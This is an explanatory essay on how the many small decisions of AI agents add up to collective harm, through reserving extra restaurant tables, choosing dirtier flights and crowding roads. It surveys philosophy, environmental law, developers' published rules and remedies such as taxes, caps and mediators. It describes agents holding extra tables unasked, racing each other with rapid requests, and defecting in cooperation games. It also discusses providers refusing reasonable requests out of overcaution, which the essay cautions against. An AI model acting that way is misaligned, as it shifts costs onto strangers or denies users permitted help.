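Nefsky's own answer is that an act can help bring about a result without making the difference to whether it happens. Each pint can help relieve the men, even if they would feel the same without it. This matches how people usually think about contributing to a large effort. But it leaves open how strong a reason this gives someone to act, and an agent would need to know that to decide whether a $3 convenience for its user is worth the harm to others.

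### Linear, convex and threshold harms

The severity of the inefficacy problem depends on how the harm grows. When harm is proportional to use, every act adds the same amount, so there is no threshold. In the earlier example, losses of 0.000015 cents per decision added up to $15 for each person, which could not have happened if each loss had been zero.

The problem is weakest for congestion, because we can calculate how much time one more driver costs the others. The calculation also supports Parfit's argument against assigning each person an equal share of the total harm. When all 10,000 drivers take the narrow road, they each spend an hour on it, for a total of 10,000 hours. Taking one driver off the road would cut that total by almost two hours, because he would save his own hour and nearly an hour spread across everyone else. When harm is convex, meaning each additional act adds more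 harm than the last, an equal share of the total is less than what one more act adds.

Even a delay of 0.36 seconds can make someone's day worse. Suppose the other drivers, about 10,000 of them, are on their way to catch a train that runs every ten minutes, and they reach the station at random moments. Almost all of them will catch the same train as they would have without the delay, but on average six will just miss it and wait ten minutes for the next one. Together those six lose an hour, the same as 10,000 delays of 0.36 seconds.

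The argument that one agent's decision makes no difference is hardest to dismiss when harm occurs only past a threshold. In the earlier example, 100 agents each had a 50% chance of sending a request, and the booking system failed if it received more than 60. One agent's request makes the difference only if exactly 60 of the other 99 agents also send one, which happens on about 0.9% of evenings. If a crash costs diners and restaurants $1,000 in total, the request does about $9 of expected harm. If the system could handle 90 requests, the chance that one request would cause a crash would be practically zero.

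Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, reports Budolfson's argument that even if one car trip pushed carbon emissions past a dangerous threshold, the rest of the world would have crossed it a moment later anyway. Nefsky replies that the trip would make a difference if emissions peaked just at the threshold, but she thinks the chance of this is tiny. Both may underestimate the effect of a single trip, because carbon builds up in the air. If people eventually stop emitting it, skipping one trip leaves the final total slightly lower.

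### One booking, one year or one default

Sometimes an act looks negligible only because we judge it in too small a unit. Spiekermann discusses a short Sunday drive, whose emissions may be too small to harm anyone perceptibly. The driver's emissions over a year are not so small, and Spiekermann thinks we should judge those instead, because the total is what matters. He also quotes an estimate that the lifetime emissions of a typical person in a rich country deprive someone of more than six months of healthy life.

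Nefsky gives another reason to look at the whole pattern. She imagines Ms Lavish, who drives a large SUV for fun most Sundays, and Ms Green, who lives frugally and occasionally drives her old car to the woods. One of Green's trips may produce exactly the same emissions and pleasure as one of Lavish's. If we judge the two trips by expected value, both are wrong or neither is. Nefsky finds it implausible to condemn Green for a rare outing. She suggests that people have a duty to avoid such acts enough of the time, rather than every time.

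An agent that considers only the trip it is booking can't tell Lavish from Green. To do so, it would need a record of what its user had done that year and some idea of how much is too much.

Looking at a longer period doesn't help when each person acts only once, because a torturer who presses his button a single time has no larger pattern of behavior to judge. Spiekermann sketches a solution, which is to look at the smallest groups of acts that together make a noticeable difference. Suppose the victim never notices one extra press but always notices two. On this view, a torturer does wrong by pressing if his press might combine with someone else's to cause pain the victim can feel. If the other 999 have already pressed and can't take it back, the last press is permissible, though Parfit was inclined to disagree.

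The choice of unit matters more when agents share a model. Suppose the 100 agents in the booking example either all send a request or all hold back. The system then crashes on half of all evenings. But on those evenings 99 requests would also crash it, so no single agent could prevent the crash by holding back. The expected harm of a single request therefore falls from $9 to zero, even though crashes are far more common.

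Spiekermann's sketch was meant for harms that grow gradually, but it would still count against each request here, because any 40 of the agents could together have prevented the crash and there was a real chance that all 40 would hold back. Another approach is to judge the provider's default, which makes the decision for all the agents at once. The table compares the choice of which unit to judge for these crashes and for the earlier example of two flights.

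| What we judge | Extra CO2 from always choosing the cheaper flight | Effect on crashes when all agents decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| One booking or request | 70 kg | None |
| One user's year, with four flights | 280 kg | None |
| Everything that agents do under one default | 70,000 tonnes from a million bookings | Crashes on 50% of evenings, instead of 2% if agents decided independently |

For the flights, the choice of unit affects only how easy the harm is to see. But the harm from the crashes doesn't appear in any single request or any one user's year, so adding up the effect of each request, holding the others fixed, gives a total of zero.

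## Why does reviewing decisions one at a time miss the total?

Most checks on AI agents cover a single decision. The agent weighs one request before it acts, the user approves one purchase, or a tester scores the model's response to one prompt. In this single-decision review, an action is judged acceptable or not based only on the action and its own effects. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact with one another.

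### One booking under review

A tester reviewing the agent that holds a second restaurant table until shortly before dinner would check that it found a table, told the truth, kept to the budget and broke no law. The agent would pass, even though in the earlier example its second table gained the user 50 cents and cost other people $2.00.

That net loss of $1.50 is reasonable to ignore if it happens once. If a reviewer earning $30 an hour spent three minutes on each booking, the review would cost $1.50, as much as it could save. But if the same decision recurs, someone could spend a 40-hour week studying it, at a cost of $1,200, and settle it for every later booking. The study would pay for itself after preventing 800 second reservations.

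The reviewer also doesn't see the other bookings. Suppose a town has 400 tables on a Friday and 320 parties who want dinner, which leaves 80 spare. The first 80 parties to book a second table keep nobody from eating. Each second booking after that takes a table from a party that is still looking. A reviewer who sees only one conversation can't tell the 10th second booking from the 100th.

Even a reviewer who could see how many tables were free might compare the booking with the wrong baseline. Suppose a provider approves any update to its agents that cuts the number of tables left for other people by no more than 1%. After 100 updates that each cut the full 1%, only 37% of the original tables would be left. If the provider had compared each update with the situation before the first one, it would have seen at the 11th that the total loss had passed 10%. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly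 described a similar mistake in 1995. Each generation of researchers treated the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so they underestimated how far stocks had already fallen.

A harmful act can also look justified when conditions have already worsened. Once many agents each reserve two tables and restaurants overbook in response, a single reservation becomes unreliable. A reviewer may then reasonably approve a second reservation as a precaution.

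Finally, some harm arises only when agents run together. Suppose an agent checks a full restaurant for cancellations every five minutes, and halves the interval whenever another customer gets there first. Tested alone, it sends 24 requests in two hours. If two such agents compete and each halves its interval eight times, both will check about once a second. At that rate, each would send 6,144 requests in two hours, with no better chance of getting the table than before. A reviewer could know everything about the restaurant and still miss this race, because it starts only when the second agent arrives. Experiments with agents sharing roads and energy reserves have produced joint failures of this kind.

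### The railway and the marsh

The economist Alfred Kahn described the general problem in a 1966 article, *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. It ran in all weather, but people took it mainly when snow or fog stopped them from driving or flying. It earned too little on other days, so it closed. Each traveller chose sensibly for each trip, but nobody asked them whether they wanted to lose the railway.

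Suppose 10,000 residents would each pay $20 a year to have a train available in bad weather, and the railway needs another $150,000 a year to stay open. Together they value the service at $200,000 a year, so closing it would be a mistake. But a person deciding whether to drive on a sunny Tuesday considers only that trip. Kahn argued that many small choices can produce a result that the same people would have rejected if they had faced it as one large choice.

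The ecologist William Odum applied the idea to nature in 1982. He wrote that almost half of the coastal marshes in Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970. Landowners and officials had made hundreds of separate decisions to convert small pieces of marsh, and no one had planned the overall loss. He wrote that the Everglades in Florida were similarly damaged by many decisions about wells, canals, roads and housing, none of which aimed to dry out a national park. Odum wanted scientists, planners and politicians to make decisions at the scale of the whole marsh or river system.

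### A law that counted cumulative effects

By then, the United States had a rule meant to prevent this. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, told agencies to count a project's "cumulative impact", meaning its effect when added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever took them. Under the definition, such impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

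An agency reviewing a permit to fill one acre of marsh therefore also had to consider the acres that others had filled and were likely to fill. The rules let agencies skip detailed study of each routine action, but only after they had determined that actions of that type had no significant effect, individually or cumulatively. The rules have changed repeatedly since 2020.

| Year | What changed |
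|---|---|
| 1978 | The council defines cumulative impact and requires agencies to consider it |
| 2020 | The first Trump administration repeals the definition and limits review to effects with a reasonably close causal relationship to the project |
| 2022 | The Biden administration restores cumulative effects |
| 2023 | Congress amends the Act to require study of "reasonably foreseeable" effects, without using the word "cumulative" |
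| 2025 | The second Trump administration withdraws all of the council's regulations, and the Supreme Court allows agencies to leave out the effects of separate projects |
| 2026 | The council makes the withdrawal final in January |

The withdrawal left no government-wide definition of cumulative effects, and each agency now follows its own procedures. In its February 2025 guidance, the council said that agencies must still study reasonably foreseeable effects, whether or not they are considered cumulative. California's environmental law and the EU's directive on environmental assessments still require cumulative analysis.

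The Supreme Court case *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* shows why governments become less willing to count total effects. It concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. Opponents said the agency that approved the railway should have studied the additional drilling and refining it would encourage. The court replied that these were separate projects over which the agency had no authority, and complained that environmental review had come to delay projects. The Council on Environmental Quality had earlier found that a full environmental study took four and a half years on average.

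Even the 1978 rule only required agencies to count the total, so an agency that had studied the loss of a marsh could still approve the next permit. The provider of an AI agent is in a better position in some respects, because it knows how many bookings its agents make and can change all the agents with one update.

### Judging the policy that every copy follows

The alternative to reviewing decisions one at a time is to judge the policy. The provider asks what will happen if every copy of the agent holds a second table whenever a user makes this kind of request, rather than whether one agent should hold one for one user.

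Suppose 1% of the 2.5 million people who use Muse on a given day ask it to book a restaurant. If the agent always holds a second table, users gain $12,500 a day and other people lose $50,000. The net loss is $37,500 a day, or nearly $14 million a year. These figures assume that each second table costs others $2.00 on average, which would be too high in a town with plenty of free tables and too low in a full one.

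The provider's choice of default is a single decision that affects 25,000 bookings a day, so the provider can't call its effect negligible, even if a user may have that excuse for one booking. Because this argument depends on size, a start-up whose agent makes 50 bookings a day across a whole country could still claim that its default has a negligible effect.

Judging the policy also allows rules that would make no sense for a single decision. For example, a policy could assign random charging times to the electric cars on one street, although a reviewer looking at one car would see no reason to make it wait.

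### What developers' published rules say

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, released in January 2026 to set out how Claude should behave, comes close to policy-level judgement. It describes Claude's responses as "more like *policies* than individual choices", because many people send similar messages. Claude should imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer.

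Anthropic's examples of this exercise concern misuse, such as a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas. Imagining 1,000 users helps there because a few of them may have bad intentions. In the restaurant case, all 1,000 users are honest and want dinner, so Claude would find no bad intentions. Claude would find the problem with the same exercise if it added up the effects of giving each user a second table.

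In the constitution, Anthropic also warns that because Claude operates at scale, its errors can compound or repeat across conversations and become harder to correct. Anthropic gives this as a reason for Claude to behave conventionally and not take drastic action on its own, for example when Claude suspects an operator of fraud. This is sensible advice for rare emergencies, but it doesn't help when the conventional behaviour causes the harm, as when every agent tries to get its user the best available table.

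Other passages apply more directly to strangers. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people. Claude should consider how many people a harm affects. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate to the other side without representing that side's interests. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what a user requests. If the user asked for one table, the second reservation was the agent's own idea and needs more justification.

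According to the constitution, Anthropic can also detect patterns across many interactions that Claude may not see in a single conversation, and can turn what it learns into more specific guidelines. Such guidelines are a practical way to bring knowledge of totals into individual decisions. However, Anthropic cautions that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, since revised, combines fixed rules with defaults that users or developers can override. It says that model behaviour alone can't reduce every risk from AI. One risk it lists is a model pursuing the wrong objective, for instance by deleting all of a user's files when she asks it to clean up her desktop. An agent that holds two tables for its user hasn't made this mistake, because it understood her and served her well.

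OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. Under that division of labour, a dot shouldn't decide by itself to give up a table for the good of the town. That responsibility falls on OpenAI when it chooses how dots behave by default.

### What if everybody did that?

People often judge small harms by asking what would happen if everyone did the same, which philosophers call universalisation. In *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020), Sydney Levine and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. In one of their stories, people who fish on a lake can switch to a more effective hook. The fish survive if a few people switch but die out if everyone does. Participants judged it less acceptable for one man to switch when many others also wanted the new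 hook, although his fishing did no more harm than when few others wanted it. The researchers found similar patterns in children.

The test therefore depends on how many people would want to do the same thing. In the town with 80 spare tables, a second reservation would be harmless if a quarter of the 320 parties wanted one. If half of them did, they would hold 160 extra tables, and up to 80 parties could go without dinner. A person has to guess how many others would want a second table, but an AI provider can estimate it from its records, so the question is much less hypothetical for AI agents.

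The answer also depends on how the act is described. If everyone in town reserved a table at the same small restaurant for 7 p.m., the restaurant couldn't seat them all, yet nobody thinks it is wrong for one family to eat there. "Reserving a table" passes the test, but "reserving more tables than you need" may not. Someone has to decide which description fits, and an agent looking for permission could choose a very narrow one.

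Universalisation also gives poor advice when people need to do different things. When drivers choose between two roads, either road jams if everyone takes it, so both choices fail the test. A policy of choosing at random passes. A provider should therefore ask which rule, possibly a random one, would work best if all its agents followed it.

### Testing a whole population

A population-level test runs many agents in a shared environment and measures the joint outcome. A provider could test the booking agent by simulating the town with its 400 tables, giving 320 agents a party each, and counting how many parties eat. It would then repeat the test with the second reservation switched off. The difference between the two counts is the effect of the policy, including any races or panics that occur only when the agents interact.

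Such tests cost more than scoring single responses. If each of the 320 agents makes 24 decisions and the provider runs the simulation ten times, the total is 76,800 decisions, which at 5 cents each cost $3,840. Any large provider can afford that. But real towns contain agents from several companies. With five companies, each running few, some or many agents, there are 243 possible mixtures, and testing them all would cost over $900,000. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues warn in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that evaluating whole populations quickly becomes complex and costly for this reason.

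A simulation may also give results that don't hold in the real world. Hammond and colleagues recommend studying how well such tests match actual deployments. One way to check is to introduce a new behaviour gradually. But the usual method, giving it to a random half of users and comparing them with the other half, can be badly misleading.

Suppose 100 parties want 80 tables, so 80% of them normally eat. The provider lets half of the agents hold second tables, and five tables end up empty. Of the 50 parties whose agents have the new behaviour, 45 eat (90%), compared with 30 of the other 50 (60%), so the new behaviour looks excellent. But part of that gap exists because those agents took tables from the comparison group. When all 100 agents have the new behaviour, ten tables stay empty and only 70 parties eat. To detect this, the provider would have to switch the behaviour on in some towns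 and off in others, then compare the towns.

Once agents from many companies are active, someone also needs to monitor them. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) conclude that testing single agents is necessary but not sufficient. Some failures arise from interactions between agents and are outside any one organisation's control. No company can tell how many other agents use the same model as its own, and the infrastructure to monitor whole populations of agents on the open internet doesn't exist yet.

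Even counting the users behind the agents is hard. Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which had over 1.5 million registered agents. Security researchers could trace them to only about 17,000 people. A restaurant that received 90 requests from agents might have 90 interested customers or just one. Reid and colleagues' report mainly concerns agents that organisations deploy. It does not directly analyse dealings between consumers' agents, for which records may be even poorer.

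### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires something close to policy-level review for the most powerful general-purpose models. Their providers must assess and reduce "systemic risks" that could arise from developing, selling or using them. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties took effect in August 2025.

It is uncertain whether the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk cover the sum of many small harms. The Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and its effects on society as a whole, which would suit an agent with millions of users. But the risk must also be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Holding two restaurant tables for one user takes no such capability, since a simple program could do it. A provider could therefore argue that the harm comes from the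 number of agents, not their capabilities.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can comply. It requires them to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include risks to the environment and economic security. A provider could therefore include emissions from its agents' bookings, but it has much more freedom to decide that the emissions don't matter enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU.

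The EU's Digital Services Act takes a similar approach to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must remove individual illegal posts and also assess the risks from the design of their services, including their recommendation systems. It is less clear how the law applies to a personal agent, which is not an ordinary platform or search engine.

### The danger of overriding users

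Judging policies gives providers an excuse to refuse reasonable requests. Almost anything sounds harmful when multiplied by a million, and a user may have a good reason the provider didn't foresee. For example, someone organising a dinner for a relative in a wheelchair may need to hold two tables until she knows which restaurant has a working lift. Anthropic warns Claude not to refuse requests because of possible but highly unlikely harms, and says being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

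A default that users can override answers much of this objection. The agent could hold one table unless the user asks for two. If one user in ten asks, the policy still removes 90% of the second reservations, and the woman with the disabled relative gets what she needs. The provider changes only what the agent does without being asked. Policy-level review can also show that agents don't need to be restricted, for example when a website has plenty of spare capacity even if they all use it at once.

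The objection still holds where the total is a guess. Nobody has measured how many tables personal agents leave empty, so a provider that restricted its users today would be relying on assumptions like the ones in these examples. It could start by collecting the figures, which does users no harm as long as it protects their privacy.

### Dividing a total between providers

It is also hard to say who is responsible for a total. Suppose a booking system crashes if it gets more than 100 requests a minute, and two providers each have agents that send a combined 60. Either provider could have prevented the crash by holding back its agents, so each seems responsible for all of it. But if a third provider's agents also send 60, the system would still crash without the requests from any one provider, so none of them seems responsible.

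Responsibility is also spread among the companies behind a single agent. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe a chain that runs from the developer of a model, through companies that adapt it, to the user, and finally to the person who is affected by what the AI does but had no part in it. No one sees the whole chain, since the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, and the user knows her own purpose but not the weaknesses. Reed and colleagues, writing about regulated businesses such as banks, suggest dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

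By that standard, the provider of a personal agent has a large share. Meta and OpenAI each develop the model, run the agent and set its defaults, so one company controls much of the chain. This is harder to argue for open-source tools such as OpenClaw, where the person who installs the agent may choose the model and settings.

A provider can choose its default by comparing the likely results of sending 60 requests and sending 30, given what it expects the other providers to do. It doesn't need to divide the blame for the crash, as a court awarding compensation would. But with three providers, one company's restraint might achieve nothing, and the comparison would then give it no reason to change. Reviewing each provider's policy separately can therefore repeat, on a larger scale, the mistake of reviewing decisions one at a time.

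### Whether providers have a mandate

Nobody elected Meta or OpenAI to decide how much a stranger's dinner matters compared with a user's convenience. People disagree about such tradeoffs, and a company that weighs society's interests may favour its own. For example, a provider that sells advertising to restaurants might conclude that sending more diners to those restaurants serves the public interest.

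But providers can't avoid the choice by doing nothing, because letting an agent hold unlimited tables is also a default. They can choose how much to decide themselves. Most people would probably agree that a reserved table shouldn't stand empty, so a provider assumes little authority by acting on that. Whether an agent should pay $40 more for a flight with lower emissions is more controversial, and the provider could leave it to the user or to legislators. Publishing the defaults lets other people object to them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that people should have a say in the values built into the institutions that govern AI agents, as long as people bear the consequences.

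Providers could also put Kahn's question to their users by asking whether everyone's agent should hold two tables or one. If everyone who loses a table is also a user, each user gains 50 cents from her own second table and loses an average of $2.00 because of other people's. She would be better off voting for one table, even though she prefers two whenever her own agent makes a booking. But such a vote would leave out people who don't use agents, the volunteers who maintain free software, and anyone who will live with the emissions in 2100.

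## Who could limit the total, and what would it cost users?

Besides the provider, a government could limit the combined harm by taxing it, a booking site could limit requests, and agents could make agreements with one another. These parties know different things and control different agents, so the best remedy depends on who can measure the harm and on how it grows.

| Remedy | Who acts | What they must know | Harm it fits best | Use so far |
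|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price or tax | Government or host | What one more decision costs other people | Harm in proportion to use, congestion | Data-centre electricity; simulated markets |
| Cap or quota | Government or host | The highest safe total | Harm past a limit | Simulated fisheries |
| Rate limit and agent identification | Host | Its own load and who is asking | Overloaded services | In use |
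| Random choice | Provider or host | Roughly how many agents are choosing | Crowding by similar agents | Word games |
| Coordination by the provider | Provider | Where its own agents are going | Congestion among its own users | Car chargers, not personal agents |
| Mediator or contract | The agents and a third party | Who has joined and what they did | Conflicts between a few parties | Games with two or three players |
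| Bargaining | The people harmed and those harming them | What each person would accept | Local harm to people who can be found | Mostly proposals |

### Prices and taxes

In the earlier example, holding a second restaurant table was worth 50 cents to the user and cost other people $2.00. If the restaurant charged $2.00 for the extra table, an agent acting only in its user's interest would stop holding it. The woman who needs to know which restaurant has a working lift might value the second table at $10, so she could still hold both. Economists call a charge equal to the marginal external cost a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. It works whether or not the agent weighs the harm to other people, and nobody has to judge whether the user has a good reason.

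A toll can also relieve Pigou's narrow road, where the trip time rises to 60 minutes as the road fills, while the wide road always takes 60. When half of the 10,000 drivers use the narrow road, one more driver there delays the others by a total of 30 minutes. If everyone values an hour at $20, the right toll is $10. A 30-minute trip with a $10 toll is as attractive as a free 60-minute trip, so the even split lasts, and the average trip falls from 60 minutes to 45.

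But the toll alone leaves drivers no better off, because those on the fast road pay as much as the time they save is worth. The gain is the $50,000 that the toll raises. That is $5 per driver if it is shared equally, but drivers get nothing if someone else keeps the money.

For flights, the size of a carbon tax would depend on how much damage CO2 does. Daniel Bressler's model estimated this at $37 a tonne excluding deaths and $258 including them. The dirtier of the two flights in the earlier example emitted 70 kg more per passenger, so the tax would add between $2.60 and $18 more to its fare than to the cleaner flight's. An agent looking for the cheapest flight would then choose the cleaner one, unless the dirtier one had originally been cheaper by more than that amount.

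Most proposals for taxing AI would not have this effect. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses taxes on data centres' electricity, on AI's carbon emissions and on the number of calculations each company runs. It also describes Korinek and Lockwood's proposed "token tax" on the AI output that companies sell to users. These taxes would discourage long searches but hardly affect which flight the agent chose, because booking either one takes about the same amount of computing. At $258 a tonne, the carbon tax on the electricity for one booking would be about a cent.

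Governments have started with data centres' electricity. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Ohio makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 therefore pays for 85. The rule reduces the risk that households will pay for equipment built to meet demand that never arrives.

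Faivre and Cen explain that taxing electricity use encourages efficiency, while taxing reserved capacity encourages companies to make their demand more predictable. Utilities already measure electricity and water use, but separating AI's share from that of other computing is harder. For example, it is unclear whether a tax on AI should cover the power used to produce search results that later help train a model. Companies might also move their computing to places with lower taxes. Faivre and Cen add that taxes are poorly suited to some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

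They also see practical advantages in a tax. Tax authorities already know how to audit companies, and the revenue could pay for specialists to oversee AI. In the US Senate, tax bills can pass with a simple majority, while many other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

### Caps and quotas

A tax is risky when harm begins suddenly. In the earlier fishery, which could regrow by at most 100 units per round, agents would eventually wipe out the fish if a regulator set the tax slightly too low. A cap of 100 would prevent this however much the agents tried to take. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1974 that when regulators don't know how much it will cost people to cut back, a cap tends to work better if each added unit does much more harm than the last, and a tax if each unit does about the same harm.

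The cost of a cap to users depends on how the regulator divides it. Suppose each of 100 users may take one unit, but one would pay $50 for a second unit and another values hers at $5. Fixed quotas waste $45 of possible benefit. If the two can trade, both gain and the total stays at 100. But trading favours people with more money, who may outbid someone with a greater need.

A cap also requires someone to count what everyone takes. Reid and colleagues recommend that the operator of a shared environment enforce quotas or rationing directly, and slow or pause all agents when total use reaches a dangerous level. They would keep that level secret so that agents can't exploit it, but this also prevents users from planning around it.

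### What hosts can do

A host can set limits without waiting for a new law, and its rules apply to every company's agents. For example, a booking site could stop the earlier race between two agents for a table by letting each customer check for cancellations only once every five minutes, without leaving either user worse off.

The limit has to apply to each person, because a user could get around a per-agent limit by running ten agents. Payment companies have begun to identify agents, though for a different purpose. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. It lets the shop and the banks involved see that an agent made a purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar systems around the same time. These systems can't limit searches that never lead to a payment, which make up much of the load.

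*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) discusses a broader proposal for agent identifiers, records of what agents do and continuous monitoring. Such records could reveal a lot about users, such as the illnesses they look up and the people they meet. But a site may not need to know who a user is. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let an agent prove its user has enough money without revealing her balance. A similar proof could show that a request comes from a real person who hasn't reached her daily limit.

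Hosts can also use their control over access to protect their own business. FitzGerald (2026), in *The Corner Newsletter*, describes a lawsuit in which Amazon is trying to keep the AI company Perplexity's agents off its website. Amazon earns money from ads shown to human shoppers and has its own shopping assistant. When a site like this blocks agents, outsiders may struggle to tell whether it is trying to prevent overload or block competitors.

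Even a host with good intentions has little reason to limit harm that happens elsewhere. A travel site can charge for excessive searches because they slow down its servers, but it loses nothing when a customer picks a flight with higher emissions.

### Choosing at random

Random choice requires the least information. If 1,000 agents look for medical appointments at exactly 9:00, the clinic's website gets 1,000 requests at once. If each agent first waits a random time of up to ten minutes, the site gets fewer than two requests a second on average. Early office networks used the same method. When two computers sent messages at the same time and the messages collided, each computer waited a random time before trying again.

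The average wait of five minutes matters little if there are plenty of appointments, but if there are few, an agent that doesn't wait will take them all. The clinic can remove this advantage by collecting every request that arrives in the first ten minutes and drawing lots. The economist Eric Budish, who helped measure the races on the London Stock Exchange, has similarly proposed that stock exchanges process orders in batches, so that arriving a few millionths of a second earlier would rarely matter.

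### When providers direct the traffic

A provider can coordinate its users without asking them to negotiate. It could assign their agents to different roads or give the agents different information, since Ezaki and colleagues found that travel time fell when only a minority received a warning. The benefit depends on how many providers there are.

Let x be the share of all drivers on the narrow road, so that the trip there takes 60x minutes. There are k providers with equal numbers of users, and each tries to minimise its own users' average time. If a provider's users on the narrow road make up a share s of all drivers, the provider minimises:

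60x × s + 60 × (1/k − s)

The first term is the time its users spend on the narrow road, and the second is the time they spend on the wide one. Each extra driver it sends to the narrow road also raises x slightly. The provider does best when x + s = 1. Since the providers are identical, s = x/k, which gives:

share on the narrow road = k/(k + 1)

average time = 60 × (1 − k/(k + 1)²)

The results in the table are arithmetic on Pigou's invented roads, not findings from an experiment.

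| Providers | Share on the narrow road | Trip on the narrow road | Average over both roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 min | 45 min |
| 2 | 66.7% | 40 min | 46.7 min |
| 4 | 80% | 48 min | 50.4 min |
| 10 | 90.9% | 54.5 min | 55 min |
| Very many | Almost 100% | Almost 60 min | Almost 60 min |

With four providers and 10,000 drivers, each provider sends 2,000 users down the narrow road. Sending one more would save that driver 12 minutes, but the provider's other users there would lose 12 minutes in total, so it has no reason to send more. It ignores the 36 minutes that the 6,000 drivers on that road who use other providers would lose between them. With fewer providers, more of the delay falls on each provider's own users, so each sends a smaller share of them down the narrow road.

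A single provider can reach the 45-minute average only by sending half its users the slow way each day, even though any one of them could save 30 minutes by refusing. If it rotates them, each user's trip takes 30 minutes on half of the days and 60 on the other half. Everyone is then better off on average, and even the slow trip takes no longer than it did when all the drivers used the narrow road. A user with a plane to catch would still need a way to swap days. She would also have to trust the provider not to reserve the fast road for people who pay more.

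The provider still ignores harm to people who aren't its users. Suppose each car on the narrow road also disturbs the people living beside it, and the disturbance is as bad as 12 minutes of delay. The best share of drivers on that road would then fall from 50% to 40%. A single provider serving every driver would still send 50% there, unless the residents were also its customers and it counted what happened to them at home. Carbon is a harder case, because most of the people who will bear the harm aren't anyone's customers yet.

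### The price of a powerful provider

Most of the time saved doesn't require a monopoly. Going from very many providers to one saves 15 minutes per trip, but going to four saves 9.6 and going to two saves 13.3. Merging the last two providers saves only another 1.7 minutes, worth about 56 cents at $20 an hour, so users would be worse off if the remaining provider then raised its price by more than that per trip.

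Von Thun expects dominant providers to exploit their position. They could charge sellers unreasonable commissions, impose unfair terms and collect valuable commercial data. He also thinks users will find agents harder to leave than chatbots, because an agent learns their preferences and connects to their email and bank. He wants regulators to stop large technology companies from favouring their own agents, and to require systems that make switching easy.

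Easy switching would protect users from high prices but would also make it harder for a provider to restrain its agents. Suppose one provider serves a quarter of all drivers and directs them for their joint benefit, while everyone else's agents simply take the faster road. The provider's best choice is to send half its users down each road. The narrow road then carries 87.5% of drivers and takes 52.5 minutes.

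The provider's own users average 56.25 minutes, and everyone else takes 52.5. Both groups are better off than with no restraint, when everyone takes 60 minutes, but the restrained agents' users save less time. If they notice and switch providers, everyone's trip goes back to 60 minutes. If a rule required every provider to split its users evenly between the roads, everyone would average 45 minutes.

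Reid and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint doesn't effectively protect a shared resource, because unrestrained agents quickly take more. This conclusion is too strong for cases where users lose very little through restraint. Few people would change providers for a second restaurant table that gives them 50 cents' worth of convenience, especially if their agent already knew their preferences. But switching is a serious problem when the restrained agent repeatedly loses something its user cares about, such as a doctor's appointment or a cheap apartment.

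Providers could agree with each other to restrain their agents. But such an agreement between competitors may break competition law, particularly if it limits how hard their agents bargain. A rule set by a government or host avoids that problem.

### Mediators and contracts

Agents may be able to bind themselves without a regulator. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six language models and four games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. In the best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, each player scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, or refuse to cooperate. If only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the other player scores 0. Without additional rules, all the models defected throughout.

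The researchers then let the agents use a mediator, a trusted third party that chooses on a player's behalf. For example, a mediator might announce that it will cooperate for both players if both join, but defect for a player who joins alone. If one player has joined, the other scores 2 by joining and at most 1 by staying out, so even a selfish agent has reason to join.

Players could also sign contracts to pay each other for certain actions. Suppose anyone who defects must pay the other player 1.5 points. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 1.5 points instead of 3, which is less than the 2 points from cooperating. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 1.5 and defecting earns only 1, because the two payments cancel out.

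Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts and mediators worked best. Playing the same game repeatedly helped much less when partners changed, which is a problem for personal agents because they mostly deal with strangers. The mechanisms produced more cooperation when the researchers simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread, whereas this competition favours selfish players in the original games.

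These games had only two or three players, and it would be harder to make the mediator's threat work among 10,000 drivers. If the mediator refuses to cooperate unless everyone joins, one absent driver ruins the arrangement. But if it cooperates without that driver, staying out becomes attractive, as it was for the users of unrestrained agents.

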